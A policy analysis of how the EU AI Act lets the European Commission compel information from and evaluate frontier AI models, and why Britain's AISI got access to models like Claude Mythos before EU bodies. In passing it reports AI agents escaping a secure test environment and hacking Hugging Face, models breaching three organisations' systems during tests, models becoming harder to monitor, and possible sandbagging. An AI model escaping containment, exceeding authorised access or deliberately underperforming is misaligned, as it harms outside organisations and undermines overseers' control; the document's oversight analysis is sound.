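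Embedded testers could in principle follow a model through development instead of getting access a few days before release. They could also observe the company's internal use of its models, which AISI identified after the July incident as a possible source of harm. But they would still be there at the company's invitation, and a rival government would ask who chose and paid them.

At the end of September, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord on AI, which provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, so the accord does not by itself put anyone inside the companies to test the models.

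## What can the European Commission compel AI companies to tell it?

AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its maker agrees, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require companies to cooperate. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, noted that the Commission's powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, so they cover American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

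The powers to compel information from AI companies come from the AI Act, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will use them. These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act.

### Documents and information

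Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for any other information needed to check its compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for it. The Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

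Providers of models with systemic risk have the most information to hand over. They must assess and reduce those risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, as the certification company Nemko explains. The Commission can therefore ask them for internal risk assessments, test results and incident records.

The Commission does not have to suspect a breach before it requests information from an AI company under Article 91 of the AI Act. But the information has to be necessary for checking compliance with the Act, so the Commission could not use this power simply to prepare for a diplomatic meeting.

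### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It may check a provider's compliance if the answers to a request under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

An alert from the Scientific Panel is the most obvious reason for a systemic-risk investigation. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. At least a simple majority of members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which is 31 votes on a full panel.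 The Commission may then use any of its powers, but it doesn't have to.

The procedural rules allow the Commission to demand much deeper access than voluntary testers usually get. It can ask for source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system while it is running, and its access may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. It may set minimum speeds for this access, and the company must not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

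On paper, these rules would solve several of the problems that AISI and Apollo Research had with OpenAI's models, such as the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing reasoning summaries for Astra. Direct access to the weights would also help testers who suspected a model of deliberately scoring below its ability.

The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers ask. A company that knew the questions could train its next model on them, intentionally or not, which would make the test less useful.

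The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, such as Apollo and Irregular, because they have tested models for providers. Providers may challenge an expert's independence or competence, and the Commission may end the appointment if the challenge is clearly justified.

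### Corrections and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation. It may require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if one of its own evaluations has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a company's documents alone are not enough for it to order such measures. The article also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, or to have it withdrawn or recalled, and does not explicitly require an evaluation first.

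A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the procedural rules allow it to keep a model off the market while it investigates, even before it opens formal proceedings.

Sources give different maximum fines, mainly because the Act has several. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the limit at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

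| Maximum fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|
| 3% of turnover or €15 million | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access |
| 7% of turnover or €35 million | Prohibited uses of AI |
| 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | Misleading national authorities or certification bodies about AI systems |

The 7% figure appears in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), which is about one of the prohibited uses. Christoph gives 1% as the maximum fine for ignoring an information request, but Article 101 sets the limit at 3%. He probably took the 1% figure from the rule on misleading national authorities, which Mondaq describes. He calculated that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent.

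Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and send it preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

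### Models beyond the Commission's reach

The Commission cannot compel a company to hand over documents about a model that the company keeps off the EU market or, in most cases, uses only internally. It may therefore have the weakest rights to information about a company's most capable model during the months when the company is deciding whom to trust with it.

Research before release is outside the Act too, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes it. Stan's article said the Commission could evaluate models before release, but Article 92 mentions no such right. Once a model is on the market, however, the Commission can ask how the company trained and tested it.

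Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission loses little knowledge of frontier risk through this delay, because nearly all the models that caused alarm in 2026 are newer.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler is also closer to the events, since his firm represents AI providers in the EU.

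One of the two sets of requests dealt with copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. This set matters to writers and publishers but has little to do with large-scale harm.

The other set dealt with safety. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On security, the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

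Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request, though they can be liable for a misleading reply. Under Article 91, providers of models must answer. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies that received the safety questions had replied and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

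### The escaped agents

The safety questions followed two incidents that tested how well companies report safety problems. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The Next Web reported that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. About 700 agents took part, according to METR. In the other incident, Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

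OpenAI and Anthropic could not report their incidents promptly because they did not know about them promptly. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but it disclosed them at the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

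Commission officials initially told reporters, on 31 July, that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to a story carried by Euronext. For the Hugging Face attack, this can only mean that OpenAI told them about its own role, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Virkkunen was less satisfied when she met Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission lacked a full picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that other companies had also had incidents and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her account is compatible with the officials' statement in July, which covered only what the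 two companies had disclosed by then.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

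Two press reports suggest that the Commission had asked about the incidents earlier, but both were probably about the August requests, which Virkkunen described as general questions to all the main companies. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the attacks. Five days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews linked the requests to the same two incidents and said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

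Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed. Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption for research puts testing out of the Commission's reach. This argument is strongest for models not yet released. The Next Web described Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, as the company's flagship, which suggests that it was already on sale. If so, the exemption would not clearly apply.

The companies also have an argument based on timing. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission could enforce them. The companies answered the August questions anyway, so the Commission has not yet had to defend its reading of the law in court.

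### Compared with testing

No test could answer some of the Commission's November questions. An evaluator with full access to Sol could measure how often it attacks outside targets in a simulation, as AISI did with Astra, but could not find out how many times Sol had already done so inside OpenAI, or whether OpenAI had since changed its procedures. Only OpenAI has those records, and AISI has no legal right to see them.

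Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic would risk a fine if it refused the Commission access to a model on the EU market.

But companies write the answers themselves, and a fine deters a false answer only if the Commission is likely to discover it. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion is tempted to leave an embarrassing incident out of its reply. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the Commission has a 50% chance of finding out, the expected fine is at most €300 million. If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which some companies might accept to protect the launch of a new model.

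The Commission has a few ways to improve its chances of learning about problems. The AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Victims and journalists will expose some incidents, as they did in July. However, these sources are much more likely to reveal a break-in than a flawed safety test, which may go unnoticed outside the company.

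Martino Lena sees a problem even when companies answer honestly, because they decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation. When Astra refused requests in some capability tests, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the tasks and counted the refusals as successes. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company might count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally capable model. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of such choices and require each provider to state and justify its own. This would make companies' results easier to compare, but the Commission would still need to test the models to know whether the results were true.

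In November the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about evaluation results and how much computing power a company has used. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

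Virkkunen's defence was that requests for information are always the first step and that investigations could follow. The Act partly supports her. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after it has found the answers to a formal request insufficient, and documents that a company volunteered do not count as answers. Even if Euronews was right that the voluntary documents were inadequate, the AI Office had to ask formally before it could test the model on that ground.

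The defence is weaker for systemic risk. The AI Office could have opened an evaluation of a model on the EU market as soon as its powers began, without waiting for anybody's answers. It may have had practical reasons not to, since the procedural rules took effect only on 10 August and it has few staff.

Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a slow start does not have to mean weak enforcement. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph, who compares the law with the AI Act, argues that they persuaded platforms to take it more seriously. By that standard, the Commission was not yet late in enforcing the AI Act in November 2026.

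The Commission may be unable to show Washington or Beijing much of what it learns. Under the procedural rules, it must generally protect business secrets and other confidential information that it obtains for its proceedings. It can disclose such information if there is an overriding interest, but it must first notify the company and allow at least a week for objections. The outside experts must also keep what they see confidential. AISI can publish its own tests, but the Commission could often share only its conclusion, which a government that doubted European impartiality could not easily check.

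## Why did Britain test Claude Mythos months before the EU could?

The Commission could not yet use these powers in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. It chose 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, as the core group and gave access to another 40 unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

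AISI had the model too, and published its first test results the Monday after the announcement. The Commission did not report any EU test of a Mythos model until September. Britain had an experienced testing institute and the EU did not, which suggests that expertise leads to access. But Britain and the EU differed in other ways, and the order of events helps show which differences mattered.

### From April to September

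In April POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned from these talks something about how the model worked, but it could not test the model.

Pressure grew in May, when thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to ask for access for ENISA (TNW, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. On 11 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials had met the company four or five times without getting access (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). He also welcomed OpenAI's offer to share its own latest model. On 13 May AISI published results from its second round of Mythos tests, on a newer version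 of the model (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Commission officials then went to San Francisco to ask for access to the model. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gave 28 May as the expected date of the meetings, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates them to 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

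The US government intervened before the two sides had agreed on terms. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 June, according to the German broadcaster DW: Mythos 5, mostly for vetted organisations, and Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everybody.

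The government relaxed the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but the government had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, and the Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, selected partners | Tested in April | No reported access |
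| Mythos 5 | 9 June, mostly vetted partners | Testing by late July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, selected partners | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release | Access within about a week of release |

The usual figure of a five-month delay is the time between Britain's first test of Mythos Preview and the EU's first test of Mythos 5. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after its release and about six weeks after AISI was running it.

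The two bodies probably also got different kinds of access. AISI can test models with the companies' filters switched off. ENISA, one of about 200 organisations in the programme, is allowed to use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. TNW notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received.

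### AISI's track record

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer in May that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had "a proven track record". By then AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, according to The Decoder. The AI Office had over 125 staff and its own safety unit, but the previous autumn it still had important leadership posts to fill, and its rigid pay scales made it hard to recruit from industry.

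Law's explanation fits what happened in April well. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before and could start at once, whereas any EU body would have had to negotiate its first agreement. The way OpenAI shared Astra also supports it. AISI tested Astra before release, while ENISA got it afterwards, and AISI's experience is the most obvious reason for the difference.

This explanation fits Anthropic's offer to ENISA less well. The agency is unlikely to have built much of a record between April and the end of May. The difference by then was that the Commission had lobbied hard and sent officials to California.

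Mythos 5.1 is a bigger problem for Law's explanation. AISI had more experience in September than in April, yet it did not get the model before release. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations did. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If Anthropic had chosen its testers by skill, AISI should have been among the first to get the model.

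### Secure handling

Law suggested that Anthropic also wanted to limit the risk of leaks and avoid bureaucracy. Testing a hacking model may produce a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, which would help attackers if it leaked.

The events of early June support this. Once Anthropic had made its offer, the discussions turned to "secure access", a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). According to Digital Watch, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. It had also not settled which body would handle such models. When OpenAI made its offer in May, Regnier could not say whether ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission department above it would receive the model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

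Security arrangements cannot explain the whole of the summer's delay, because from 12 June the American order would have blocked ENISA however well it had prepared. ENISA also began testing before the EU had finished its planned secure testing platform. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the platform in July, and ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, aim to have it ready by the end of 2026.

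Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with AISI after AISI's own security failure in July. OpenAI let it test Astra before release, and AISI's researchers ran further experiments on Mythos 5 for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The companies might not have forgiven ENISA so easily if its first test had led to a similar failure.

The incident also doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If Anthropic had been worried only about AISI's security, it would not have excluded every other foreign organisation.

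### Washington's consent

Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in May because of security concerns. If so, either the White House had softened its position by the time Anthropic made its offer to ENISA at the end of the month, or the company went ahead anyway. Washington did not object to British access in the same way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch in June.

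The June order made no exception for allies. Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern, but that it understood the cause to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company later said, in a statement published by MLex (2026), that Amazon researchers had found the method. So the order cut Europeans off, but it did not begin as a dispute with Europe. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to limit foreigners' access to AI models.

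Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also argued that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

When the government relaxed the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners, so ENISA's access in September probably had American approval. AISI was using Mythos 5 within four weeks of the announcement. The public clearance covered only American organisations, so the US government had presumably approved AISI's access separately.

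By September even Britain's position was weaker. According to ITPro, POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the request. An American official told POLITICO that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that statement if the Americans had tested Astra first.

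Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something like this. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

Washington's consent is the explanation that matters most for mediation. A European body can test unreleased American models only while the American government allows it, and Beijing knows this. A treaty could oblige both governments to admit a tester, but Europe would first have to earn a reputation for testing, and Washington would decide which American models it could test. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CEPS complained that the EU was "queuing" for access and urged the AI Office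 to learn to evaluate hacking abilities in-house. This would make the AI Office a better tester, but Washington could still withhold models from it.

### Commercial choice and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic may have preferred to deal with its customers and closest partners. In mid-April it planned to bring Mythos to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Banks do not test AI models for governments, so AISI's expertise would not explain why they were due to get access before the EU's agencies. But this was only a plan, and Britain may have had other advantages, such as easier relations with Washington.

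OpenAI's lead executive in the talks, the former British finance minister George Osborne, offered the Commission access to a model with strong hacking abilities while Anthropic was still refusing access to its own. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes the offer as part of an effort by Anthropic's competitors to present themselves as alternatives. OpenAI's plan also covered European businesses and governments, which were possible customers.

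The EU may have had to wait for OpenAI's model too. Schaefer wrote on 12 May that OpenAI had already shared it, but a day earlier Regnier had spoken only of an "intention" and "potential access". In September the Commission's spokesman said that ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model, before it received Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

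Even so, OpenAI was willing to deal with the same inexperienced AI Office that Anthropic kept waiting. GPT-5.5 was not obviously safer to share, since it had completed AISI's simulated network attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. Both companies also answered to the American government.

Anthropic may have had more to fear from that government. The company had refused to let its models be used in certain kinds of warfare, and was then left out of a deal to supply AI for classified networks. That would have given it good reason not to defy the White House over Mythos, but this is a guess, as Anthropic has not given its reasons.

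### The law before and after 2 August

Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market. If it had, the company would have had binding obligations. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it was unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that was blocked in the EU but used to attack software there, and that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing.

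This is why the Commission could not force Anthropic to share the model in April, but Britain's earlier access needs another explanation because AISI has no legal power over AI companies.

Regnier had promised in May that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began on 2 August. ENISA got access less than six weeks after that date, but the AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to evaluate models, and Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began. TNW therefore went too far in presenting the access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration". The approaching deadline may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but the Commission has not said so.

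The new powers did not get the EU access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not given to anyone outside the United States. But the Commission might have an indirect route through Fable 5, which Techzine describes as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Fable 5 returned to the world market in July, and the procedural rules let the Commission ask for the same access as a company's own employees, so it could try to evaluate the model without its safeguards. Anthropic would probably challenge such a request, and Washington might object.

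It is also too early to say what ENISA has learned. Its 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity kept the threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July and did not yet account for the effect of AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). That period ended before ENISA received Mythos 5, so the rating can't be used to judge the quality of its tests.

### How much one case can prove

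In April Britain had an institute with a track record, secure procedures and a close working relationship with the American government, while the EU's agencies were weak on all three. So the difference in treatment that month cannot show which advantage mattered most.

September is more useful evidence because the advantages no longer coincided. ENISA got Mythos 5 without a testing record comparable to AISI's, and AISI failed to get Mythos 5.1 despite its record. Expertise was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for access. It may still have helped AISI get access sooner when Washington did not object, as the early test of Astra suggests, but the evidence covers only two American companies over a few months.

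Britain's experience in October also suggests this. Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He said his confidence about access came from "the conversations we've had" and warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

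## Who tests AI models for the EU and its member states?

The EU has no single equivalent of AISI. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models, but ENISA received Mythos 5 and Astra, and private contractors are preparing many of the AI Office's tests. France has its own evaluation institute. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU had access to most of the latest models and that ENISA was among those testing them, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. Europe's ability to use such tests in diplomacy depends partly on who runs them and who keeps the knowledge gained from them.

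### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen was replying to a Polish member who had asked, after the alarm over Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

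The Office took two years to reach the size the Commission had promised at the start. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would begin work with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but in autumn 2025 it had a little over 125.

Staff counts from the summer of 2026 are hard to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people on 28 July. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit at the end of September.

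Stan and the New York Times were probably counting the same unit. If McNeil's 38 newcomers had joined that unit, it would have had more than 70 members by September. They may have gone to other units, or their posts may still have been vacant. McNeil may also have mistaken the unit's existing staff for new hires, since 38 lies between the other two figures.

New staff at the Office do not always test models. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. In May, Christoph also expected an amendment to the AI Act to give the Office new duties, such as supervising AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model.

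Forty people is a small staff for the safety unit's work. Divided evenly among the five kinds of risk that the Office has asked contractors to study, they would form teams of eight, and the Office also has to read the companies' replies to its questions. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and does not have to enforce a law. Christoph notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was also larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

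The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks made the same demand in an open letter in September, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would be about four times the present safety unit. The Commission was also planning for 160 people in 2025, but for the whole Office. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

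### Why the Office struggles to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. That is good pay by university standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions.

The search is harder because Commission staff must be EU citizens and there is political pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality was very small and that many had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Hiring also takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

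The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But at least two of its staff left for organisations like these in 2025, and the safety unit had no head when Transformer published its article.

Britain avoided several of these problems by design. AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service posts and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The autumn 2026 budget added £120 million for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

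Some of the difference comes from choices the EU could copy. It could pay specialists outside the normal scale or set up a testing body with its own staff rules. In the meantime it has hired contractors, who do not have to be EU citizens.

### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office announced that it would seek outside contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. The contracts, divided into six lots, were worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

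| Lot | Subject | Budget | What a tester would want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Does the model help people to make or use such weapons? |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Can it find security holes and write tools to exploit them? |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Does it deceive its operators or act against their instructions? |
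| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Can it change people's minds by deceptive means? |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million for lots 5 and 6 together | Does its wide use harm people's rights or society? |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation | (see lot 5) | How can the Office run tests on agents? |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender text sets out similar tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They organise workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. They also develop new evaluation tools for the Commission's private use and bring existing ones into its system.

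A risk model breaks a disaster into the steps that lead to it, so testers can concentrate on the steps where AI matters most. Suppose an attacker has to find a workable plan (50% likely), obtain the materials (20%), make the agent (10%) and release it (50%). Each figure assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so the attacker's overall chance is 0.5%. An AI model that raises the chance of making the agent from 10% to 30% triples the overall chance to 1.5%. One that raises the chance of finding a plan from 50% to 60% increases the overall chance only to 0.6%.

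With such a risk model, the Office would test whether an AI model can help make the agent before testing whether it can help plan the attack. It could set the threshold at the score where the AI model's help begins to change the outcome. The probabilities are the weak point, because few people have attempted such attacks and experts have to estimate most of the numbers. Two groups of experts may therefore choose different thresholds.

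An American–Chinese promise about weapons would need to define "serious help", and thresholds of this kind could also provide that definition. The two countries would have to negotiate over any threshold written for the AI Act, but a detailed draft is still a reason to consult the people who produced it.

### The consortium for weapons risks

The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety. FAR.AI announced the award in February 2026, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its main partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and AI governance.

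Three subcontractors supply narrower skills. GovAI helps describe the threats, Nemesys Insights provides expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Equistamp builds the software for evaluations.

The contract runs for three years. Besides the workshops and thresholds, FAR.AI has to bring existing tests into the framework and help standardise how the Office reports CBRN risks. It will also red-team models, which means attacking them to see whether a determined user could get dangerous help, and brief the Commission on new models, incidents and methods.

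SecureBio described its share of the work in an announcement a day later. It will adapt its own tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also build the software that runs the biological tests and check the tests' quality, partly by giving the same questions to human experts ("human baselining"). Scores are hard to interpret without this comparison. A 45% score on a virology test would be much more alarming if virologists averaged 20% than if they averaged 80%.

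The consortium's budget of €1.8 million over three years is modest for so much work. It comes to €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations, which would pay for about five full-time specialists at €120,000 each. The consortium can manage on this only by building on tests that other clients and donors have already paid for. If all six lots run for three years, the whole tender costs about €3 million a year, roughly a third of CAISI's reported budget.

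Only one of the six organisations on the CBRN lot, SaferAI in Paris, is clearly based in the EU. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights are American, and GovAI is British. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot.

### Who keeps the knowledge when the contracts end?

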